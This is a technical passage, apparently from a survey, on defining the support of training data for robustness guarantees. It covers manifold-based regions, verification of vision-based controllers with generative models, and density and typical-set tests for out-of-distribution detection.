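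A sharp corner has reach zero, because points just inside it have two nearest points, one on each side of the corner. Images can produce such corners. Suppose a white dot slides along a row of black pixels, and the camera divides its brightness between the two nearest pixels in proportion to its position. In pixel space, the image moves along a straight line until the dot is centred on a pixel, and then turns by 120 degrees. Blur from a real lens rounds off the corner, but the reach may still be smaller than the noise, and then no value of τ satisfies both limits.

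### Estimating the number of dimensions

The manifold view is useful only if the intrinsic dimension m is small. The simplest way to estimate m is to count neighbours. On an m-dimensional surface, the number n(r) of training points within a small distance r of a given point grows roughly like r^m, which gives

m ≈ log₂(n(2r) / n(r))

The local dimension of the data can be estimated by counting the training points within distance r of a point, counting again within 2r, and taking the base-2 logarithm of the ratio. Doubling the radius roughly doubles the count on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. The estimate depends on r. At distances smaller than the noise, the points scatter in every direction, and the estimate rises towards the dimension of the full space. It also depends on the sample size. With 50,000 training points, the larger ball can hold at most 50,000 times as many points as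 the smaller one, so the estimate cannot exceed about 15.6. A low estimate can therefore mean that there are too few data.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot responds to Balestriero and colleagues' measurements of a network's internal activations. Bonnasse-Gahot argues that these activations also lie on a low-dimensional surface, and that the convex hull should be computed in coordinates on that surface.

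Two artificial neurons can illustrate the argument. Both respond to a single quantity t along a bell-shaped curve, one peaking at t = 0 and the other at t = 1. The training set consists of t = 0 and t = 1, and the test inputs are all the values in between, so every test input lies in the hull. In the plane of the two responses, however, the inputs trace an arc that meets the straight line between the training points only at its ends, so the same test inputs all lie outside the hull. For example, if the responses are e^(−2t²) and e^(−2(t−1)²), the training points are (1, 0.14) and (0.14, 1). The midpoint of the line between them is (0.57, 0.57), but the input t = 0.5 produces (0.61, 0.61).

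To find the hidden coordinates of real networks, Bonnasse-Gahot trained several image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the 128 activations of the last layer before the output. An autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input through a narrow middle layer, then learned to reconstruct these activations from 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers while the classifier stayed frozen. Bonnasse-Gahot replaced the true activations with the reconstructed ones and measured the classifier's accuracy on test images. If accuracy did not drop, the middle layer was wide enough. On artificial data with a known intrinsic dimension, accuracy stopped improving when the width of the middle layer reached that dimension.

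The image classifiers kept their accuracy with eight coordinates, and in some cases with four. Better classifiers needed fewer coordinates, and CIFAR-10 seemed to need more than MNIST. According to the paper, these figures agree with estimates that Ma and colleagues (2018) and Ansuini and colleagues (2019) obtained with other techniques. Almost all test images fell inside the hull of the training images with 2, 4 or 8 coordinates, but about half did with 16.

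In the 16-dimensional case, Bonnasse-Gahot could compare hull membership with closeness to the training data. A logistic regression predicted whether the network would classify a test image correctly, based on whether the image was in the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the main predictor, and closer images were more likely to be classified correctly. Hull membership also helped for one type of network on MNIST, but not reliably for the other networks and datasets. The link between distance and accuracy was stronger in better classifiers, and it was absent only for some measures of distance in one poorly performing type of network on CIFAR-10.

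These results show that the hull can contain most new inputs in the right coordinates, but those coordinates come from a fitted autoencoder, and another autoencoder may produce different ones. For example, the new point (0, 0.1) lies inside the triangle formed by the training points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The smooth, reversible map from (u, v) to (u, v + u²) moves the training points to (−1, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2) but leaves the new point at (0, 0.1), which is now outside their triangle.

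The experiment also measures the dimension of a classifier's activations rather than that of photographs. A classifier that only has to separate ten classes can discard most of what varies in an image, so four to eight coordinates may describe little beyond its decision. The autoencoder also assigns coordinates to any activations, including those that random noise produces, so a membership test would have to check that the reconstruction is close to the original, which is the role of τ.

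### Learning the surface from samples

Niyogi, Smale and Weinberger (2004), in *Finding the Homology of Submanifolds with High Confidence from Random Samples*, work out how many training points it takes to recover the surface M itself from a union of balls around those points. If the balls have the right radius ε and the sample is dense enough, the union shrinks continuously onto M without tearing. It then has the same homology as M, including the same number of separate pieces and holes.

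Dense enough means that every point of the surface has a training point within ε/2. For N independent points spread evenly over M and an ε below half the reach, the theorem guarantees the correct homology with probability at least 1 − δ if

N > β₁ (ln β₂ + ln(1/δ)), with β₁ ≈ vol(M) / v(ε/4) and β₂ ≈ vol(M) / v(ε/8)

Here vol(M) is the m-dimensional volume of the surface and v(r) is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius r. The exact formula includes a small correction for curvature. The dimension of the surrounding space does not appear, which is a large improvement on estimating a support that fills the whole space. But the intrinsic dimension m is still in the exponent, because a ball of half the radius has only 1/2^m of the volume. The table gives the result for a sphere of radius 1, with ε near its upper limit of one half and 99% confidence.

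| Intrinsic dimension | Training points that suffice |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 3,000 |
| 8 | about 3.6 billion |
| 20 | about 8.5 × 10²⁰ |

Fewer points may be enough in practice, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. But it also assumes that the points are spread evenly over the surface. Real data are much sparser in some parts than in others, and the sparsest part determines whether the sample is dense enough.

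Later work relaxed the conditions. *Minimax Rates for Homology Inference* (2011) shows that under several models of noise it is possible to clean a sample in which some points lie far from the surface. *Tight bounds for the learning of homotopy* (2022) gives a condition for a suitable radius to exist. If every point of the surface has a training point within a distance a, and every training point lies within a distance b of the surface, it is enough that

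a + √2 · b ≤ (√2 − 1) · reach

Without noise, the gaps in the sample can be up to about 41% of the reach. If the gaps and the noise are equally large, each can be at most about 17% of the reach. Checking either condition requires knowing the reach, which we can't determine from a finite sample without further assumptions. The surface could have a small fold or a narrow gap between the training points without changing the sample.

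Fefferman and colleagues ask whether the data lie near a suitable surface in the first place. They consider all surfaces of dimension m in a ball of radius 1 whose volume is at most V and whose reach is at least a chosen value, written rch here. Their algorithm takes independent samples and establishes one of two statements, with a small chance δ of error. Either there is a surface, with slightly looser limits on volume and reach, whose mean squared distance from the data is at most a constant times η, or there is no surface with slightly tighter limits whose mean squared distance is at most η divided by that constant. In some cases both statements are true, and either answer is then correct. The number of samples required is of the order of

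(K ln⁴(K/η) + ln(1/δ)) / η², where K = V · (1/rch^m + 1/(η · rch)^(m/2))

Again, the result does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space, which can even be infinite. For m = 8, halving the reach multiplies K by a factor between 16 and 256. Computation grows exponentially with the number of samples, so the theorem shows that the hypothesis is testable in principle but does not provide a practical test.

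If the average of dist(x, M)² over new inputs is at most η, the share of new inputs farther than τ from the surface M, and so outside the region M_τ, is at most η/τ². For η = 0.0001 and τ = 0.1, at least 99% of new inputs fall inside M_τ.

### Separate pieces, crossings and gaps

The data may not form a single surface with the same dimension everywhere. A handwritten 1 can vary in fewer ways than a handwritten 8, and there may be no way to change a photograph of a frog smoothly into one of a ship without passing through images that aren't natural photographs. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) therefore works with a set of manifolds, following an observation by Lerman and collaborators that real data are more likely to fit several manifolds than one.

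Much of the theory still holds after this change. *Computing the homology of basic semialgebraic sets in weak exponential time* (2017) extends the result of Niyogi and colleagues to any closed and bounded set with positive reach, so the set can consist of several pieces with different dimensions. But the pieces must not cross. Where a curve passes through a sheet, some points arbitrarily close to the crossing have one nearest point on the curve and another on the sheet, so the reach is zero.

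A support made of separate pieces is a bigger problem for models that learn the surface. A decoder that turns a few coordinates into an image is a continuous function, so it maps a connected set of coordinates to a connected set of images. If the coordinates fill a box and the decoder produces both frogs and ships, it must also produce a path of images between them, whether or not any of these look natural. Developers can avoid the path by training a separate decoder for each piece, but then they have to know what the pieces are.

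Text is harder to describe as a manifold. A language model converts each token from a finite vocabulary into a fixed vector, so the possible inputs at any one position are isolated points, and the data alone do not determine a smooth surface through them.

Even when a single smooth surface fits the data well, an input on it can be far from all the training data. If the camera photographed the cup only from 0 to 180 degrees, a photograph at 270 degrees lies exactly on the curve, but the nearest training view is 90 degrees away. The back of the cup might have a crack that no training photograph shows. Suppose that the model's error h has Lipschitz constant L, and let π(x) be the point of the surface nearest to x. For any training point xᵢ,

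‖h(x)‖ ≤ ‖h(xᵢ)‖ + L · (τ + ‖π(x) − xᵢ‖)

Membership in M_τ limits only the distance from x to the surface. The distance from π(x) to the training point can still be as large as the surface itself. Bounding the error with this formula therefore requires either training points all over the surface or a region limited to the parts of the surface near them.

### Proofs about every image a generator can produce

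Engineers can also check the trained network over a whole surface, which avoids the need for nearby training data. This requires an explicit formula for the surface, which a generative model can supply. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing.

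The network receives an image of 8 by 16 grey pixels, or 128 numbers. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the runway centre line and its heading error, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering angle. The safety requirement is easy to state in terms of the aircraft's position, but nobody can write down which points in the 128-dimensional input space are images of a runway.

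Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. A GAN trains a generator to produce images that a second network, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from real ones. The generator here takes four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading error and two latent variables. The latent variables represent everything else that changes the view, such as whether a dash of the centre line is visible. The generated images therefore form a surface of at most four dimensions in the 128-dimensional space.

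Feeding the generator's output into the steering network produces a combined network with only four inputs. Katz and colleagues divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, they used a verification algorithm to bound the steering angle over all positions and headings in the cell and all latent variable values between −0.8 and 0.8. The generator often produced faulty images outside that range. They then used these bounds and the equations of motion to calculate which cells the aircraft could reach next, erring on the side of including too many.

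From a large set of starting cells, the aircraft provably never leaves the runway. If it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it provably reaches a small region near the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there. Both proofs cover every sequence of images that the generator can produce. The analysis was inconclusive for some starting cells near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards.

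The set of generated images has no thickness, so τ is in effect zero, and a real photograph will almost never match a generated one exactly. Katz and colleagues therefore measured how far each training image is from the nearest generated image for the same aircraft position and heading. Their recall metric is the share of training images within a chosen distance. Using it, they found that an alternative generator had failed to learn the dashes of the centre line. For the generator used in the proofs, even the worst-matched training image differed from its nearest generated image only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line.

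Recall does not extend the proof to real images, however, because it measures coverage only of the simulator images that trained the generator, not the effects of rain, glare or a real camera. A stronger link would need a distance r such that every real image lies within r of a generated image for the same state. If the steering angle had Lipschitz constant L in the region between them, widening each range of steering angles by L · r would extend the proof to real images. No measurement on a finite set of images can establish such an r for all real images.

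Later work tightened the proofs and used more complex images. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, analysed several steps of the control loop together so that less error accumulated. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also studied an emergency braking system with images of up to 3,072 values. They state that safety with GAN images "does not guarantee safety in the real world".

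The latent variables of a GAN have no physical meaning, so it is unclear what range of conditions a proof over them covers. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that these variables also widen the set of images far beyond what the camera produces. Their generator has no latent variables and computes one image for each state, which made the bounds on how safely the system behaves between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with a GAN. But a generator with one image per state leaves out changes in lighting, so a proof over its images does not cover them.

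In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) use latent variables that stand for physical quantities such as lighting. A box of latent values then corresponds to a stated range of conditions, which makes the region much easier to interpret. They also applied their verification procedure to the greyscale braking problem, using the GAN of Cai and colleagues. They proved 6,536 of the 10,000 cells of starting states safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464, whereas the earlier method had left 38% undecided. For the colour version, they used their own generator and a simpler perception network than the original, and reached a verdict on over 80% of the cells.

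Akinwande and colleagues' generator matches the simulator's images better than the GAN does, but not closely. On colour images not used in training, its root mean square error was 0.118 per number, compared with 0.191 for the GAN. Over the 3,072 numbers in an image, an error of 0.118 amounts to a distance of about 6.5. The researchers write that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

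*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that a guarantee of this kind depends on the quality of the generative model, but notes that when a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample, which engineers can inspect to see whether the controller or the generator is at fault. This helps less when the proof succeeds, because the verifier never checks images that the generator cannot produce.

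For simple scenes, engineers don't need a learned generator. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) presents a method that splits the scene into objects, calculates how each one moves in the image and combines the results into bounds on every pixel. The method worked on standard control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where the geometry is known exactly, but a street has no such exact description.

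The link to the real system can also be statistical. *Bridging Dimensions* (2023) runs an image-based system and a simpler stand-in from the same starting states and records the largest gap between them in each run. It then bounds the gap in a new run using conformal prediction, a method that ranks past errors to bound the next one. With 99 independent pairs of runs, the gap in a new pair is at most the 95th smallest recorded gap with probability at least 95%. Expanding the set of states the stand-in can reach by this bound gives a set that also covers the image-based system with that probability. The guarantee applies to starting states drawn from the same distribution as the test runs, so it does not cover every starting state in the region.

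## Support as a region of high probability density

If the camera never photographs the back of the cup, an image of that side still lies on the manifold of cup photographs. A region based on probability density leaves it out, because inputs that never occur have a density of zero. The density level set for a threshold λ contains every input whose density exceeds λ:

L_λ = {x : p(x) > λ}

To test a new input, engineers estimate p from the training sample, evaluate the estimate at that input and compare the result with λ.

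### What a level set offers

A level set can have any shape, including several separate pieces, a region with a hole or a curved surface. For the vehicle recorded only in towns and on motorways, a level set excludes 80 km/h, which the convex hull includes. Outliers also affect a level set less than they affect the hull, because a single corrupted record accounts for only 1/N of the estimated probability, so the density around it usually stays below the threshold.

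Engineers can also choose the coverage in advance by setting λ so that μ(L_λ) = 1 − α. With conformal prediction, this works even if the density estimate is poor. If they hold back 999 inputs and set λ to the tenth-lowest estimated density among them, a new input from the same source falls below the threshold with probability 1%. The method requires only that the inputs are drawn independently and that no estimated densities are tied. It fails for a controller that influences its own inputs, a case that Lyapunov density models address.

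Infinitely many other regions have the same coverage, as Le Lan and Dinh (2021) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 contains 95% of the probability. The whole line without the interval from −0.063 to 0.063 also contains 95%, although it includes all extremely large values and excludes the values with the highest density.

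The level set L_λ, where the density exceeds λ, has the smallest volume of any region with at least as much probability, so statisticians call it the minimum-volume set. If A is another such region, the part of A outside L_λ has at least as much probability as the part of L_λ outside A. It also has a lower density, at most λ instead of more than λ, so it takes up at least as much volume, and A is at least as large as L_λ. A small region leaves less room for inputs unlike the data.

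### Estimating the region from a sample

Devroye and Wise proposed the union of balls around the training points in 1980 as a way to detect abnormal behaviour, for example in a machine. They proved that the union converges to the true support if the radius r shrinks to zero slowly enough that N · r^d still grows without limit. The union is closely related to a simple density estimate:

p̂(x) = (number of training points within r of x) / (N · v(r))

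Here v(r) is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius r. The union of balls is the region where p̂ is above zero. A higher threshold requires several training points near x, so the region excludes the surroundings of a lone outlier.

If the density is Lipschitz, averaging it over a ball of radius r causes an error proportional to r. A smaller ball reduces this error but contains fewer points, on the order of N · r^d, which increases the random error in the estimate to roughly 1/√(N · r^d). The two errors balance when both are of the order N^(−1/(d+2)), and no estimator has a better rate for all Lipschitz densities. Smoother densities are easier to estimate. The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error.

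| Dimension | Density with a Lipschitz constant | Density whose slope also has one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 100 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

The level set inherits these rates. If p̂ differs from p by at most δ everywhere, the estimated region lies between two true level sets:

L_(λ+δ) ⊆ {x : p̂(x) > λ} ⊆ L_(λ−δ)

If the density also changes by at least c per unit of distance near the threshold, the estimated boundary is off by at most δ/c. Halving the error in the boundary therefore takes about as much extra data as halving the error in the density, apart from a logarithmic factor.

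The one-class support vector machine, which Schölkopf and colleagues introduced around 2000, looks for the region without estimating the density first. It places a bell-shaped bump k(xᵢ, x) on each training point and accepts x if

a₁ k(x₁, x) + … + a_N k(x_N, x) ≥ ρ

The weights aᵢ are non-negative, sum to one and cannot exceed 1/(νN), where the user chooses ν between 0 and 1. An optimisation program finds the weights and the threshold ρ. At the solution, at most a fraction ν of the training points lie outside the region, and at least a fraction ν have positive weights. Most weights are often zero, so the test is fast. The user must also choose the width of the bumps.

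Newer methods estimate the density with neural networks. A normalising flow is an invertible network f that turns each input x into a vector z = f(x) of the same length, and training makes these vectors resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The density of the input follows from the Gaussian density p_Z:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J_f(x)|

J_f(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f scales small volumes near x.

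Flows detect anomalies well in ordinary tables of data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared 14 methods on 47 datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen normal record scores higher than a randomly chosen anomaly. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A simple threshold on a flow's density had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, compared with 0.66 for the one-class support vector machine. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same datasets.

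There is also evidence that networks need far less data than the worst-case rates suggest. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained two networks on separate parts of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels and found that both gave almost the same log-density for each image. This shows that the estimates depend little on which images are in the sample, but they could still be wrong, since two networks with the same architecture can make the same mistake, particularly on inputs unlike any in either sample.

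### House numbers that outscore the training photographs

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested density estimates on images unlike the training data. They trained Glow, a flow model, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then evaluated it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs of the same size. Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs, when they should have been much lower.

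The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of dimensions, so a lower figure means a higher density. The average was 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.389 for house numbers. Over 3,072 dimensions, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Kim and colleagues cite a later test in which Glow's AUROC on this pair was 6.4%, far worse than guessing. A density threshold low enough to accept most CIFAR-10 photographs would accept nearly all the house numbers.

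The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A model trained on clothing gave handwritten digits higher densities than clothing, and a model trained on faces gave house numbers higher densities than faces. Two other kinds of generative model produced the same reversal on the pairs the researchers tried, and averaging five flows did not remove it. For the flow trained on CIFAR-10, images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension. The effect ran in only one direction, however. Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs higher densities than house numbers.

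Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal by the spread of the pixel values. SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it, with roughly the same average image but less variation around it. A Gaussian shows how this can raise the density. Suppose p is a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and a second dataset has the same mean but a variance of only s² in each coordinate. The average log-density of the second dataset under p is higher by

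d · (1 − s²) / 2

Suppose one dataset follows a standard Gaussian density p in d dimensions, and a second is Gaussian with the same mean but a smaller variance s² in each dimension. The second dataset's average log density under p is higher by d(1 − s²)/2, even though p is exactly the right density for the first. For d = 3,072 and s² = 0.8, the difference is about 307 nats. Nalisnick et al. (2019) derived a similar approximation for a simplified version of Glow, and it correctly predicted that a model trained on CIFAR-10 would assign higher density to SVHN images. The approximation also implies that making images greyer raises their density, and their experiments showed this.

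### The densest point of a Gaussian

In high dimensions, the point with the highest density can be very unlike a typical draw. For a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, the log-density at x is about −91.9 − ‖x‖²/2, so it is highest at the centre. A typical draw has a squared length of about 100, so its log-density is about 50 lower and its density is lower by a factor of about e⁵⁰ ≈ 5 × 10²¹. The log-density of a draw has a standard deviation of √(d/2), about 7.1, so the log-density at the centre is about seven standard deviations above the mean.

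Draws rarely land near the centre because there is so little volume there. Doubling the radius of a 100-dimensional ball multiplies its volume by about 10³⁰, and up to a distance of about 10, this growth outweighs the fall in density. The probability that a draw lands within 5 of the centre is about 10⁻¹⁵. A training sample of 50,000 points would almost certainly have none that close, so even the highest density does not imply nearby training data.

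Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, therefore propose replacing the level set with the typical set. Information theorists originally defined the typical set for long sequences of draws. For a single input, it is the region where the log-density is close to its average:

T_ε = {x : |−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε}

H is the entropy of the distribution, the average of −log p(x). For the Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a typical set that holds 95% of the probability is a shell between about 8.5 and 11.3 from the centre. The level set that holds the same probability is a solid ball of radius 11.15.

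The shell excludes the centre but has more than three times the volume of the ball, because its outer surface is slightly farther out and the hollow inside takes up less than a trillionth of the space within that surface. It is also unclear whether a safety guarantee should exclude the centre. The centre is about 10 from a typical draw, while two typical draws are about 14 apart, so if a Lipschitz constant limits the error, the bound is likely to be tighter at the centre than at an ordinary new input.

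In experiments, the typicality test worked best on batches of inputs from the same source. It compares a batch's average log-density with the average for the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected every batch of ten house numbers and only about 1% of batches of new CIFAR-10 photographs. With batches of two, it rejected 42% of the house-number batches. A membership test has to judge one input at a time, which is harder. With Glow trained on photographs of celebrities, the test could not reliably reject CIFAR-10 images, because their average log-density was closer to the training average than that of new celebrity photographs.

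### Whether the density or the estimate is at fault

If typicality explains the reversal, house numbers have a high density under the distribution behind CIFAR-10 and are absent from the data only because they occupy little volume. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, find this implausible. They argue that even unlimited samples from that distribution would include no house numbers, so the true density there should be zero and the flow's estimate is wrong.

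A very small estimation error can make a model score images that never occur above real ones. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the true distribution is uniform over a million images, each with a probability of 10⁻⁶. A model shifts 1% of the probability to 10,000 other images, giving each a probability of 10⁻⁶. Each real image now has a probability of 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so the model scores every false image above every real one. Yet 99% of its samples are real images, and its average log-probability on real data is only 0.01 below the best possible value, so neither good samples nor a good average score can rule out such an error. With only 100 false images, shifting 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them all above the real ones.

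Zhang and colleagues also object that choosing the typical set is arbitrary. They consider sequences of independent zeros and ones in which each entry is one with probability 0.75. A typical sequence of 100 entries has about 75 ones. The sequence of 100 ones is not typical, but it is 3²⁵, or about 8 × 10¹¹, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing a typical sequence with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size with more total probability, so size and total probability alone don't justify excluding the all-ones sequence.

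They also prove that no test based on a single score can detect every other distribution. For example, one can move each draw from a two-dimensional Gaussian onto a diagonal line while keeping its distance from the centre. The log-densities of the new points have the same distribution as before, so neither a density test nor a typicality test does better than chance, even though the new points all lie on a line. This seriously limits OOD detection, but it does not weaken a support-restricted guarantee, which holds for every input in its region, whatever distribution the input came from.

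The estimation-error explanation assumes that CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not overlap, which Zhang and colleagues concede is untestable. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes any two distributions overlap. This is true, but overlap alone does not explain high densities. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and an image is 5 units from every noise-free photograph, the image's density is positive but at most e^(−125,000) times the peak density of the noise.

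*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) examines why models make this error. It starts from the fact that a small region's probability is roughly its density times its volume, so a model can have a very high density around a thin set of images and still almost never generate one. In the paper's three-dimensional example, most of the probability lies near a flat sheet, and a tiny share δ lies near a distant line. If both have width σ and thickness ε, the line has the higher density whenever ε is below about σ · δ. With δ at one in a million and ε at a ten-millionth of σ, the line is ten times as dense as the sheet, although only one draw in a million comes from it.

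This would explain why the reversal runs in one direction. A model can have a high density around simple images and still rarely generate them, because they vary in few ways and so take up little volume. Complex images take up more volume, so a model with a high density around them would generate them often. Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept an input only if both its density and the local intrinsic dimension of the model's distribution around it are high. They report that this matches or beats the best earlier detectors built on the same models. To explain why the misplaced density falls on real datasets such as SVHN, they cite earlier findings that flows respond to local correlations between pixels, which very different photographs share.

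Another account starts from entropy. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on an identity for the difference in average log-density between the training distribution P and another distribution Q under a model M:

E_P[log M] − E_Q[log M] = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL(Q‖M) measures how badly M fits Q and is never negative. The left side should be positive, but it can become negative if Q has much lower entropy than P, as simple images do. The identity is compatible with both sides of the dispute. If P and Q do not overlap and M equals P, KL(Q‖M) is infinite and no reversal can occur. If M is imperfect and spreads some density over Q, KL(Q‖M) is finite and the difference in entropy can outweigh it.

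Kim and Yoon raised the entropy of the house-number images by adding faint noise. When the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the AUROC of flows trained on CIFAR-10 or on faces rose almost to 1. Since it isn't known in advance which images to disturb, their full method adds more noise to images that a separate, pretrained network rates as less similar to the training data. The method performed about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about what the image shows comes from the pretrained network, and the flow only measures the strength of the noise.

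For natural images, the typical set may not be a thin shell. Guth and colleagues found that log-densities on ImageNet vary widely, with densely textured images at the low end and sparse ones at the high end. A typical set that covers most photographs must therefore include a wide range of densities, which makes it less selective. The researchers also found that the dimension of the neighbourhood around an image varies greatly with its content, which conflicts with the idea that images lie on a single low-dimensional manifold.

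*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) noted that some energy-based models give outliers lower densities, although its experiments suggested that those densities can be inaccurate. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) checks whether the noise vector that a flow associates with an image looks like a draw from a Gaussian, instead of testing the image's density. Kim and colleagues say the reversal is rare in tabular data because such data have fewer dimensions and weaker correlations. On this view, a level set is most usable for inputs such as a short list of sensor readings and least usable for raw images.

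### How coordinates change the verdict

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density tests can fail even if the density is exactly right. They propose that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, a test's result should not depend on the coordinates used to describe the input. For example, a computer can store a photograph as pixel values or as any invertible transformation of them, and the photograph is equally ordinary in both forms.

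Density does not satisfy this principle. If z = f(x) is the new description of x, the change-of-variables formula gives its density:

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|

Changing coordinates lowers the density where it spreads points apart and raises it where it pushes them together. Suppose a factory makes square tiles with side lengths spread evenly between 1 and 3 metres. Measured by side length, all the tiles have the same density. Measured by area, the smaller tiles have higher density, and the highest-density region containing half the probability consists of tiles with sides from 1 to 2 metres. Measured by the logarithm of side length, the larger tiles have higher density, and that region consists of tiles with sides from 2 to 3 metres. A tile with 1.5-metre sides is therefore inside the region defined by area but outside the one defined by the logarithm.

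In fact, there are coordinates in which every input has the same density. In one dimension, they come from the cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability of a value up to x. Its derivative is p(x), so the density of z = F(x) is p(x)/p(x) = 1. With more dimensions, the construction handles one coordinate at a time:

z₁ = F(x₁), z₂ = F(x₂ | x₁), …, z_d = F(x_d | x₁, …, x_(d−1))

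Each new coordinate is the cumulative probability of the corresponding old coordinate, given the old coordinates before it. The Jacobian determinant of this map is the product of the conditional densities, which is p(x). Dividing p(x) by the determinant gives a new density that is again 1 everywhere. A level set then contains either all the inputs or none, and the typical set contains all of them because every log-density equals the average.

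Le Lan and Dinh next show how to give each input almost any density one likes. They choose a continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, keep the first d − 1 coordinates as they are, and replace the last one with

z_d = ∫₀^{x_d} p(x₁, …, x_(d−1), t) / s(x₁, …, x_(d−1), t) dt

The derivative of z_d with respect to x_d is p(x)/s(x), which is the Jacobian determinant of the whole map. Dividing p(x) by this determinant gives the new density, s(x). If s is 0.1 in a ball of ordinary inputs and 1 elsewhere, with a smooth transition in between, a density test rejects the ordinary inputs and accepts the rest. The construction assumes the density is positive throughout a convex space.

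Fixing the distribution in the new coordinates, for instance by requiring a standard Gaussian, does not solve the problem. In two or more dimensions, Le Lan and Dinh construct a continuous map that swaps any two chosen points but leaves the distribution unchanged, so an outlier gets the density of an ordinary input and vice versa. This also affects tests on a flow's noise vectors, because two flows can both map the data to perfect Gaussian noise but place different inputs near the centre.

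### Whether the principle is too strict

The last construction also shows that if a rule obeys the principle and derives the region R from the distribution alone, it must accept either all the points or none of them. Any map that leaves the distribution unchanged must also leave R unchanged. For any two points, there is such a map that exchanges them, so if one lies in R, the other must too. Accepting all the points amounts to using the literal support, which is the whole space for any data with Gaussian noise.

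A usable region therefore needs some information besides the distribution. Le Lan and Dinh suggest supplying it openly, as a second density b that describes what anomalies look like. The test then accepts x if

p(x) / b(x) > λ

A change of coordinates divides the data density p and the background density b by the same determinant, so their ratio stays the same. An ordinary level set of p treats b as constant, which assumes that anomalies are spread evenly through the chosen coordinates. For photographs, a constant b means comparing the data with random pixels, which resemble CIFAR-10 photographs far less than house numbers do. A background density based on general photographs would make the comparison more demanding, but engineers would have to obtain and justify it.

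For a support-restricted guarantee, the coordinates are often less arbitrary than the principle suggests. A robot's designers know how many millimetres of error a gripper can tolerate, and roughly how much noise each sensor adds. Volume measured in those units reflects knowledge of which differences between inputs matter. The error bound usually needs such units too, because it depends on distances between inputs. So the evidence that the error on a given object is small usually depends on the coordinates, even though the error itself does not.

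The definitions of the training support differ in which changes of coordinates they survive.

| Definition | Changes that leave the verdict the same |
|---|---|
| Literal support | any continuous invertible map whose inverse is also continuous |
| Ratio of two densities | any smooth invertible map with a smooth inverse, if both densities change with it |
| Level set or typical set with fixed coverage | maps that multiply all volumes by the same factor |
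| Convex hull | invertible affine maps |
| Manifold with thickness τ, or balls of fixed radius | maps that preserve distances |

Affine maps do not change which points lie inside the convex hull, because they turn a weighted average of points into the same weighted average of the transformed points. They also multiply all volumes by the same factor, so they do not change which points lie inside a density level set either.

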